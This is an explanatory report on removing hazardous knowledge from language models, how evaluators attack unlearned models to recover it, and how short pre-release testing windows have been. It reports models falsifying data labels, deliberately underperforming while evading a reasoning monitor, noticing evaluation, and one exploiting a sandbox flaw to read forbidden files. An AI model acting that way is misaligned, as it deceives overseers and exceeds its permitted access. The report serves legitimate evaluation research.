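# How long evaluators get before a model's release to test whether knowledge was removed

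## What is being tested, and why does time matter?

Large language models learn from text gathered across the internet, including text about things their developers would rather the models did not know, such as how to make a virus spread more easily or how to break into a power grid. Knowledge removal is any method that leaves a model without certain knowledge. A developer who has used such a method may make a removal claim, which is a statement that a named body of knowledge is absent from the model. The developer may then ask outside evaluators, at a government institute or an independent laboratory, to check the claim before release. The evaluators have often had only days. Whether that is long enough depends on what the checking involves, and it is much harder to show that knowledge is missing from several billion numerical weights than to show that it is there.

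### Two routes to removal

Filtering removes unwanted text from the training data before the model is trained. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline for biology. A program checks every document against a list of technical terms. Documents with two or more go to a small classifier, which estimates how likely the text is to be about the unwanted topic and discards anything above a threshold. More than 90% of documents did not need the classifier, so it added less than 1% to the computation spent on training. The drawback is that a developer has to decide what to leave out before training starts.

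Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects a forget set (text that carries the unwanted knowledge) and a retain set (text the model should still handle well), then trains the model further on both, with opposite aims. In the plainest version, which Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, set out along with its many descendants, the training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

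Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is the ordinary training loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so each training step makes the unwanted text less likely. The second term protects the model's other knowledge and abilities, and λ sets the strength of that protection. Other methods scramble the model's internal activations whenever the topic comes up, instead of directly raising the loss on the text.

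Ren and colleagues define the ideal result of unlearning as the model the developer would have got by training from scratch without the forget set. That model normally does not exist, because developers use unlearning to avoid the cost of training it, so evaluators have no clean model to compare with the unlearned one.

### Removal and suppression

When knowledge is suppressed, the model no longer shows it but still holds it in a form that takes little effort to recover. This is like a library taking a book's card out of the catalogue instead of pulping the book. A reader who asks at the desk goes home without it, but one who walks along the stacks can still find it.

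Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the difference exact. Take the question whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer, the weights should be no different, chance variation aside, from what they would have been had the true year been 1949. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights after training and U for the unlearning procedure, removal is complete when

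$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

The quantity I is mutual information. When it is zero, inspecting the weights would not help anyone guess the year. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Evaluators also cannot measure mutual information directly in a real model, so they attack the model to see what information they can extract.

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe a middle level between suppressed behaviour and true forgetting, where the internal traces of the knowledge are weaker but it may still be partly recoverable. They found that none of the methods they reviewed reached true forgetting in the strict sense of matching a retrained model.

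The word "cheap" matters in the definition of suppression because anyone with enough text and computing power can teach a model virology again. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) excludes attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since they could train their own model for that amount. A removal claim also applies only to knowledge stored in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when the relevant passage was in the prompt, so a search tool can restore some of what filtering removed.

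### The usual measure

Most of this research measures hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the set and counts 4,157 questions; the version in later use has 3,668, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). The questions cover precursors and components of dangerous knowledge, and Li, Pan and colleagues removed anything their experts judged sensitive. They kept 122 of the withheld biology questions as a private check. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the proxy tracks hazardous knowledge itself.

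Blind guessing scores 25% on average. On the 1,273 biology questions, it scores between about 22.6% and 27.4% in 95% of attempts, so a model that scores 27% can't be distinguished from one that is guessing. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may know the facts but be unable to combine them into the steps for making a weapon.

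A low score is also easy to get by wrecking the model. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, therefore subtract the damage:

$$S = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [G(M) - G(M')]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

W is the WMDP biology score, G is a weighted average of general-ability tests, M is the original model, and M′ is the unlearned one. A model that falls from 65% to 30% on WMDP and loses no general ability scores 0.35/0.40, or about 0.88. A perfect score of 1.0 means the model performs at chance on the hazardous questions and loses no general ability.

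A model can score well above the 25% floor without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology questions. They dropped every question that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. Scores can also stay high for reasons that have little to do with failed unlearning. *SHRED* (2026) reports that a substantial share of WMDP questions depend on knowledge outside the forget set supplied with the benchmark. A drop in score can be hard to interpret too. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) gives the example of two unlearning methods that both moved a model from the right option to the same wrong one, and warns that models that make identical choices can behave quite differently when they have to write an answer out.

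### The tests, and the access each needs

The easiest test is to ask the model the benchmark questions, then rephrase them, translate them, or wrap them in jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get past a model's refusals. Evaluators can do this with queries alone, but the standard way of scoring WMDP also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A to D. Comparing these probabilities prevents a refusal from hiding a known answer, but an ordinary chat window does not show them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class them as "grey-box" access, a step above plain querying.

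A tampering attack alters a model's weights or internal activations to try to bring back removed knowledge, for example by deleting selected weights or nudging the activations while the model runs. The most common kind is the relearning test, in which the evaluator fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on a small amount of data and checks whether the knowledge returns faster than the model could have learned it from scratch. Relearning requires permission to fine-tune, which a developer can grant through an interface without handing over the weights. Most other tampering attacks require the weights or an interface that gives equivalent access.

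When a model relearns facts, it is hard to decide what counts as fast. Deeb and Roger point out that the number of training steps needed to recover accuracy is not enough to tell whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. In their method, the evaluator picks facts that are unrelated to one another, fine-tunes the model on one group (628 in their set-up) and tests it on the rest (157). Learning the first group doesn't help the model answer questions about the second, so any knowledge that returns must have been in the weights before fine-tuning.

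An adaptive attack takes the most effort. Evaluators study how the particular removal method works, then design an attack against it. The idea comes from research on image classifiers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) describe how they attacked thirteen defences. They read the paper and source code for each one, formed a hypothesis about where the defence might be weak, wrote an objective for the attack to optimise, ran the attack, and revised the objective based on the results. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion may no longer hold, because AI agents can now write and debug code. But an attack on an unlearning method still has to be fitted to that method.

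The requirements of an adaptive attack depend on the method under attack, but it is safest to assume that evaluators need the model's weights. Information about the unlearning matters nearly as much. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that relearning tends to need fewer examples when their format matches that of the data used for unlearning. An evaluator who has not been told the format may spend days on the wrong one. Having checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) from both before and after unlearning also helps. *Deletion You Can Check* (2026) notes that an owner or a regulator may hold both, while an ordinary user does not.

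### Finding and not finding

A claim that knowledge was removed from a model concerns the highest accuracy that any possible attack could recover. Evaluators can measure only the highest accuracy recovered by the attacks they run, which is equal to or lower than that maximum. Che and colleagues make this point about prompts, where the worst behaviour that evaluators find is a lower bound on the worst possible behaviour.

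One sound recovery of the knowledge is therefore enough to refute the claim that it was removed. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this criterion, counting unlearning as failed if even one method recovers significant accuracy, either without changing the model's weights or by training only on data with little or no bearing on the target knowledge.

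A search that finds no remaining knowledge supports the claim of removal only to the extent that the search was long and skilled. Li and colleagues ran an automated prompt search called GCG on a model they had unlearned, got gibberish, and took this as a sign of resilience. GCG continued to seem ineffective against this type of unlearning until Łucki and colleagues adapted its objective to the unlearning method and recovered a substantial part of the knowledge. Similarly, Tramèr and colleagues broke a set of defences even though the designers of nearly all of them had run their own adaptive evaluations and found nothing seriously wrong. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives auditors rules for interpreting such results: a failed inspection rules out a pass, a missing check leaves the claim unsupported, and a pass counts only for the paths, conditions and times the tests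 covered.

Recovering the knowledge does not always refute a removal claim, because a test can put the knowledge back by itself. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on questions about some invented authors, and its score rose on questions about others. The model had been released before any of the questions were written, so it could not have read about those other authors. It had picked up patterns that the questions shared. Prompts can also carry answers. A score of 55% on a test of 1,300 four-option questions takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits of information to account for, and a 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500. This shows that a prompt has enough capacity, but does not prove that any given prompt works this way. A recovery therefore refutes a removal claim only once evaluators have shown that the knowledge came from the model, which takes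 additional time for controls such as running the same attack on a model that never had it.

### Access windows and working time

The access window is the calendar time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the model's release. Working time is the part of the window in which the evaluator can test, and it is always shorter. A window that runs from one Monday to the next has five working days. If the fine-tuning interface fails for a day and the developer wants the findings a day before launch, three are left. Developers may also change the model during the window, and then some of the finished work applies to a version they won't release.

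Charnock and colleagues report that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt old ones or re-run failed tests, which are the activities that make up an adaptive attack. Extra staff make up for some of the lack of time. A benchmark can easily be divided among many people or machines, but the second attempt at an adaptive attack has to wait for the result of the first.

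A missed route matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Outsiders can reach a closed model only through the developer's service, where they can query it and sometimes fine-tune it, and the developer can watch for misuse and change the model later. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. An attacker can then use every test described above, with no release date to meet, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

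## How long have outside evaluators had before launch?

Outside evaluators have usually had about a week before launch, judging by the testing periods whose length a developer or evaluator has published. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a Substack post by Michael Chen (miclchen), collects these figures for models released up to April 2026. Most come from system cards, the safety documents that developers publish alongside their models, or from evaluators' own reports. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research, and Chen spot-checked and corrected the results. Chen asks readers who need verified figures to check the original sources.

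### The dated record

The table's rows down to GPT-5.5 come from that compilation. The two GPT-6 Astra rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the last row from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

Five evaluators account for most of the entries. METR is a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents handle long tasks on their own. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio, another nonprofit, works on catastrophic biological risks. The other two are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A dash means the row's source does not give that detail.

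| Model and release | Evaluator | First access | Testing time | Version and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Feb 2024 | several groups | — | "a number of weeks" | one checkpoint, queries only |
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | red-teamers | early March | about 2.5 months before launch (inferred) | snapshots from several stages of training |
| o1-mini, 12 Sept 2024 | METR | 28 Aug | 12 days | — |
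| o1-preview, 12 Sept 2024 | METR | 3 Sept | 6 days | — |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Feb 2025 | METR | — | about 1 week | — |
| GPT-4.5, Feb 2025 | METR | — | 7 days | an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | — | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | — |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | METR | 10 July | three weeks | a first checkpoint four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sept 2025 | UK AISI | 22 Sept | under a week | an early snapshot |
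| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Nov 2025 | METR | 4 Nov | two weeks | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | UK AISI | 13 Nov | 8 days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | CAISI | — | one-week window | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | UK AISI | — | 3 working days | — |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | CAISI | — | one-week window | — |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 April | 8 days | two pre-release checkpoints |
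| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sept 2026 | Apollo | — | 3 days | near-final version; reasoning visible for 2 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sept 2026 | UK AISI | — | "limited", no figure | raw reasoning visible |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 Nov 2026 | SecureBio | 26 Oct | 18 days to final report | one checkpoint under several safeguard settings |

Fifteen entries since September 2024 each give a figure for one named evaluator. In ten of them, the evaluator had eight days or less. The five longer ones all concern OpenAI models, and METR was the evaluator in four of those.

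The longest window in that period was METR's with GPT-5. METR first got access four weeks, or 20 weekdays, before release, which just reaches the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most systemic risks. This count assumes that METR kept its access until release day, which miclchen could not establish from public information.

It is harder to say whether testing windows have been getting shorter. The fairest way to check is to follow one evaluator with one developer. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days for o1-preview to three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI's time with Anthropic's Claude models went from under a week to eight days and then to three working days. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 and more than twice that with GPT-6.2 Astra, but in between, Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra.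 Each series has only a handful of points, and they move in different directions. The table supports a typical window of about a week, with a range from three days to about three weeks, but not a steady decline since late 2024.

### The Financial Times report

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported a sharp decline in testing time at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of o3 had just days. People involved in the work described less thorough testing and too few resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which draws on the same report, states that some evaluators had less than a week. One current tester called the change reckless and thought OpenAI should have been growing more cautious as its models improved.

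Two of the complaints were about the kind of testing, and both bear on removed knowledge. OpenAI had committed to specialised misuse tests, for example on biological weapons, which require custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. According to The Decoder, it had run these only on older and less capable models. A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI was testing checkpoints it then kept developing, and called this bad practice.

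OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, the head of its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It said that no standard required fine-tuning, and that the company followed best practice and documented what it did.

The six months cover the whole period over which OpenAI tested GPT-4, while the few days are how long particular people had with o3, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. miclchen found that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before GPT-4 launched, but found no statement of how long any of them had the model. The two and a half months for GPT-4o likewise cover a whole red-teaming programme, in which outsiders probed a series of snapshots, and may be longer than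 any single tester worked. METR had at least 15 days with o3, so not every tester was limited to a few days. The report is good evidence that some testers were badly rushed and that OpenAI's overall testing period had shrunk a great deal since GPT-4, but weak evidence about how the typical outside evaluator's time has changed.

Heidecke's point about automation is fair for benchmarks but applies less to adaptive attacks, which evaluators have to run one after another.

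### From calendar days to working days

The entries with exact dates show how much of an access window turns into working time.

UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on Thursday 13 November 2025, eleven days before release, and tested for eight days, six of them weekdays. CAISI had one week with the same model, including at least two to three days of red-teaming. SecureBio had eight days, also including six weekdays, to assess two checkpoints of GPT-5.5.

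Apollo's case with Claude Opus 4.6 was worse. Anthropic supplied a first checkpoint on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday, then released the model on 5 February, twelve days after the first checkpoint. Apollo has indicated that its real testing window was shorter than that, and it declined to issue a formal assessment. The previous autumn, Apollo and UK AISI had each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice".

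The amount of testing also depends on staffing. Google gave outside groups several weeks with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Some worked on it full time, but others worked one to three days a week, and a group working one day a week would do only four days of work in four weeks.

GPT-6.2 Astra has the best-documented recent evaluation window. SecureBio received access on Monday 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings that Friday. OpenAI sent updated launch-candidate configurations on Friday 6 November, which left SecureBio one working week to test them before it delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio had 15 weekdays between first access and the final report. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio first received access.

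In one of its benchmarks, SecureBio asks a model for help getting dangerous DNA orders past the screening that commercial suppliers use. Earlier pre-release checkpoints had refused every such request, even with OpenAI's separate biology classifiers switched off. The first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused 2.1% of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused them all. The episode supports short windows, since SecureBio found a serious problem in the first week and OpenAI fixed it before launch. But the problem was easy to find because SecureBio already had the benchmark and knew how earlier models had scored on it.

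More computing power does not always make up for a lack of days, because evaluators also need time to work out what their results mean. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, including two days of high-throughput access to a checkpoint whose reasoning it could read. That was enough for 10,000 baseline runs and 20,000 control runs of a single simulated research task, which tested whether the model would falsify data labels. The model did so in 17 of the baseline runs, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 36 of 100. According to OpenAI, Apollo believes that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw are not substantial evidence either way, because its window was limited and the model often remarked in its reasoning that it was being evaluated (in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting).

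UK AISI could not complete its tests of how well overseers can monitor GPT-6 Astra when the model works as an agent, and it said that short testing time had limited the depth of its analysis. It also found that the model attacked outside targets in simulated security exercises. When OpenAI published the card, UK AISI was still running follow-up experiments on whether the model did this only because it had noticed that the exercises were simulated.

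### Which model did they test?

Evaluators may also have less time with the released model than the window suggests, because they spend part of it testing a version that the developer does not release. METR spent its seven days with GPT-4.5 on an earlier checkpoint, and UK AISI spent its days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an early snapshot. Apollo tested a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI describes as representative.

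How much this matters depends on what changed afterwards, and outsiders often have only the developer's word for that. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI reported that its own campaign of outside red-teaming had confirmed that the final launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly run the tests it needed to check that configuration. Transformer concludes that the public has to rely on OpenAI's word about whether the model was safe to release. That is harsh, given that OpenAI had outside red-teamers, but the government body's testing did not extend to the final safeguards.

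Late changes to a model are a bigger problem for claims that knowledge was removed than for most other claims. If a tester measures a model's skill at virology and the developer then trains it a little more, the measurement is probably still roughly right. But if the tester found that the model had no knowledge of virology, a little more training can bring that knowledge back, just as a relearning test can.

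### The missing cases

Developers and evaluators have published the length of only some testing windows. miclchen left out models whose outside testing had no disclosed duration, and notes that there were many, so the table may not represent the industry. It is unclear which way this skews the results, since a developer might withhold an embarrassingly short window or might not think the number worth printing. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists three days for Apollo but no figure for SecureBio or for Irregular, a security company that tested the model's hacking skills.

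Evaluators' own accounts also give uneven detail about timing. METR (2026) lists, without dates, what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final checkpoint, a version with safeguards removed, raw reasoning, a set-up guide, and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, and its abstract doesn't make clear whether the testing came before or after the release.

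Contracts may explain why some evaluators don't say how long they had. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes sample contract terms that require outside testers to submit publications for written approval and that treat the agreement's own terms as confidential. An evaluator who signed such terms might well need permission to say how many days it had. OpenAI often grants permission, and several evaluators' reports that it cleared are public. Still, in most of the arrangements in the table, the developer could veto what the evaluator published.

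An evaluator that could test one model may get no time with the next before launch. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving UK AISI access beforehand, although it did give access to similar US organisations, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. UK AISI had been able to test the previous version, Mythos 5, even though that model was also restricted to selected US organisations, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

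Outsiders also tested models that have no row in the table. Anthropic describes METR's testing of Mythos 5 as consistent with its own view that the model was still well below Anthropic's engineers at automated AI research. An outside partner found Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its sandbox to read files it should not have been able to read, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. The table also omits Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so it is a poor guide to Anthropic's and Google's practice after the spring of 2026. It leaves out Microsoft's AI red team, which had more than 70 experts and several weeks with GPT-5, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor and so hardly counts as an outsider.

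### Did anyone test for removed knowledge?

Miclchen's compilation, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and SecureBio's summary of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra do not record any outside evaluator fine-tuning a model, holding its weights, or trying to recover knowledge that the developer had removed. Without the weights or the ability to fine-tune, evaluators cannot run relearning tests or most other tampering attacks.

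Evaluators sometimes got generous access in other ways. The deepest access in these accounts was to a "railfree" model. SecureBio's was a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, either in the model or around it. Jailbreak testers of GPT-6 Astra got what OpenAI calls grey-box access, with feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. A railfree variant would help somewhat in checking a removal claim, because refusals would no longer hide any knowledge that remained in the model, but evaluators could still only ask it questions and read its answers.

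One reason nobody tested for removed knowledge is that these developers mostly did not claim to have removed any. OpenAI protects against biological misuse of GPT-6 Astra by training the model to refuse, using classifiers and monitors that can block an answer as the model produces it, and acting against suspicious accounts. These measures leave the knowledge in place, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 84.8% of a sample of 400 WMDP questions. SecureBio and the other evaluators were measuring how much a model knows and whether its safeguards hold, which did not require fine-tuning.

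OpenAI ran WMDP to see whether GPT-6 Astra could underperform on purpose without getting caught. The model's score dropped to 68.9% when it was told to do badly. When OpenAI also told it to evade detection, a monitor reading its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong, whereas the same monitor had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model doing this covertly. The model was following instructions, and nothing here suggests that it hides its knowledge unprompted. But a low score from a model this capable is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than the same score from the small models in most unlearning research, and an evaluator with three days and a query interface has few ways to tell whether knowledge is missing or hidden.

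The closest thing to a tampering test before a release involved gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The worry was that someone could download the weights and fine-tune the model to be dangerously capable in biology or hacking, so OpenAI did the adversarial fine-tuning itself. It then spent several weeks sharing its methods and results with outside assessors, who recommended changes. OpenAI says few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for large worst-case experiments of this kind, so it made more sense for outsiders to review the work than to repeat it.

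That argument is reasonable for this experiment, which aimed to push the model as far as it would go, but much less convincing for a relearning test, which needs very little data. The assessors' comments on gpt-oss led OpenAI to change the final fine-tuning procedure, and OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest. However, the assessors had no chance to try an attack of their own before the weights were public.

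## How long do relearning and tampering tests take?

A relearning test on a small model can take minutes, while a thorough series of tests on a very large model can take weeks. The time depends partly on the model's size and partly on what the evaluators want to find out. To check whether an unlearned model still holds some knowledge, they can often fine-tune it for a few hundred steps (a step is one update of the weights, made from one batch of text). To measure how much training an attacker would need to restore the knowledge, they have to keep training until it returns or the budget runs out.

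### The steps of an audit

Nobody seems to have published a timetable for a complete relearning audit, so the day counts are estimates. They assume three people who have run such tests before, a model with fewer than ten billion parameters, and an existing benchmark.

Setting up access takes one or two days. The evaluators download the weights, or get the developer's fine-tuning interface to work, and then try to reproduce the developer's scores. A mismatch often means they have the wrong checkpoint or prompt format. Memory is the main obstacle with larger models. Ordinary fine-tuning of every weight needs about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 6.9-billion-parameter model needs about 110 gigabytes, which fits on one or two high-end processors. A 400-billion-parameter model needs about 6,400 gigabytes, more than the 5,120 available on sixty-four 80-gigabyte processors. The evaluators would need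 more processors, bigger ones, or a lighter method such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. A team without working code for a model that size could easily lose a week during setup.

Preparing the data takes another day or two. The evaluators need material to fine-tune on and unrelated questions to test with. If no suitable questions exist, preparing the data becomes the slowest step. The WMDP datasets and evaluations cost more than $200,000 to make, according to O'Brien and colleagues. A smaller set is possible for harmless facts. For *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions to forget and 500 to retain, on niche historical topics such as the Cod Wars and the Salem witch trials. Evaluators can do most of this work before they have the model if the developer tells them what it removed.

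Measuring a baseline takes half a day to a day. The evaluators score the model under test, the version from before unlearning if they have it, and ideally a control model that never had the knowledge. The control guards against false recoveries. O'Brien and colleagues unexpectedly found one when they trained their filtered models on deliberately false biology to strengthen them, and scores on real biology questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the biology-themed text had tuned the models to patterns in the multiple-choice questions.

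The number of test questions limits how small a recovery evaluators can detect. With the 157 held-out facts that Deeb and Roger used, a model guessing among four options will score within about 7 percentage points of 25% in 95% of attempts. With 868 questions, the margin is about 3 points.

Strict scoring also adds work. Singh and colleagues asked each question in 15 paraphrases, once alone and once after three unrelated questions with their answers, and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. For 100 questions, that is 3,000 answers for another language model to mark. The extra work was worthwhile because measured accuracy after unlearning was up to 43% higher than when each question was asked once. But repeating the test for 150 fine-tuned models would mean marking 450,000 answers.

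Fine-tuning a small model takes between half an hour and a day. Evaluators can't know which settings will bring the knowledge back, so they try a range. Testing every combination of five learning rates, five training datasets, two fine-tuning methods and three random seeds would take 150 runs. Published tests have been much smaller. O'Brien and colleagues ran four fine-tuning attacks on each model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) used a single setting for every model they attacked.

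The evaluators then spend about half a day checking that the model still works, because a model whose knowledge does not return may be broken. Ataee and Triantafillou attacked 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Three of these regained at most 1.2 percentage points, but unlearning had also badly damaged their general knowledge, so the small gain is not good evidence of resistance. Three others regained almost nothing because unlearning had barely changed them in the first place.

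Writing the report takes one to three days, including time to re-run surprising results and let the developer correct factual errors. The whole audit takes four to nine and a half working days, or fewer if people can work on different steps at once. For a small model, most of that is staff time.

### How quickly unlearned knowledge comes back

Early tests found that further training could reverse unlearning. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on either 10 examples from the forget set or 1,000 from the retain set. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) later reused this design. Deeb and Roger trained models on some of the forgotten facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on the others. Che and colleagues undid leading unlearning methods within 16 fine-tuning steps. After reviewing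 these early findings and similar work, O'Brien and colleagues concluded that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

Later tests of the same methods had similar results. Ataee and Triantafillou trained each unlearned model for five passes over 50 documents from the forget set, in batches of four, or a little over 60 steps. A model unlearned with RMU, the method that Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, regained 27 percentage points on the biology and cybersecurity questions, and one unlearned with a variant called Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Both models regained about as much as they had lost. RMU had cut accuracy by 48% of its original value, and models that fell to chance (25%) had lost 55%, so the original score must have been around 56% and RMU's loss about 27 points.

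The attack was also fast. On a machine with three Nvidia A100 processors, the 500-step unlearning runs took 10 to 15 minutes, so 60 similar steps would take about two minutes. The researchers' main diagnostic, which measures how sensitive each weight is to text on the forgotten topic, took far longer. Running it with its companion measures took two to three hours per model, or nine to ten for a 32-billion-parameter model. Among the 11 attacked models, those that changed more on this diagnostic tended to recover more, but evaluators short on time would learn more about recovery by running the attack.

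Some newer unlearning methods resist relearning better. Singh and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer "No idea" to questions it was meant to forget, using a loss function chosen to disturb the rest of the model as little as possible. Under their strict scoring, accuracy on the forgotten facts fell from 76% to zero. They then retrained the model on two of the five forgotten topics and tested it on the other three. It answered 5% of those questions correctly after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000.

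They did not report that test for rival methods, but a gentler one undid two of them. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, or on the retain set, brought those two back to between 40% and 53%. The new method resisted better after longer unlearning. Fine-tuning on the retain set brought back 23% of the forgotten answers after 200 steps of unlearning, but only 3% after 400 steps.

The rise from 5% to 15% matters for planning an audit because evaluators who stopped at 200 steps would have missed most of what came back by 1,000. But the test had only about 60 questions (three topics with about 20 each), so the rise is from roughly three correct answers to nine.

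The fastest recovery is the least informative because it came from training the model directly on the removed text. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) removed a secret sentence from a toy model with 810,496 parameters, less than a thousandth the size of the smallest models usually tested for hazardous knowledge. When they trained the edited model on the secret, it came back in one to three steps, but the unedited model, which had never lost the secret, took two steps by the same measure. Training a model on an answer teaches it the answer, whether or not the answer was still there. When they trained the edited model on background text instead, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps. The toy result is therefore weak evidence of how quickly real hazardous knowledge returns, but it shows why evaluators have to keep the test answers out of the training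 data.

### Tampering without fine-tuning

Several other tampering attacks need little or no training, and a prepared team can run them in a few hours. One compares a model's average internal activations before and after unlearning, then removes the difference while the unlearned model is running. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also took this attack from Łucki and colleagues. Evaluators can try it only if the developer gives them the checkpoint from before unlearning.

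An even simpler test is to store the weights at lower precision, as people routinely do to run models on cheaper hardware. This has restored knowledge in models treated with several earlier unlearning methods, but Singh and colleagues found that neither 8-bit nor 4-bit precision restored the unlearned knowledge in their model.

Evaluators can also search for a small change to a model's activations that makes it answer correctly. O'Brien and colleagues optimised such changes on 32 questions for 64 steps. The attack worked surprisingly well on filtered models with multiple-choice questions, but failed when the model had to rate each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. They think the models may have learned tricks for multiple-choice questions, so a quick result like this needs checking in a second test format before it counts as recovered knowledge.

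A different kind of quick test uses a probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect from a model's activations whether the model still encodes something. Rupa and Andy trained probes to recognise memorised text, mostly software licences, and found that the probes could still recognise it after every unlearning method they tried, even when the model no longer recited it. After their own method, the probe got nearly every answer backwards, which put its accuracy well below chance but meant that anyone could still recover the information by flipping its answers. They warn auditors against taking a low probe score as evidence of erasure. Nobody has shown that the approach works for hazardous knowledge, which is spread over many texts and doesn't depend on exact wording.

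### Why filtered models take longer to test

When developers filter a subject out of the training data, the model may have no hidden knowledge to recover. Evaluators are then measuring how long it takes to teach the model the subject, which requires far more text than recovering hidden knowledge.

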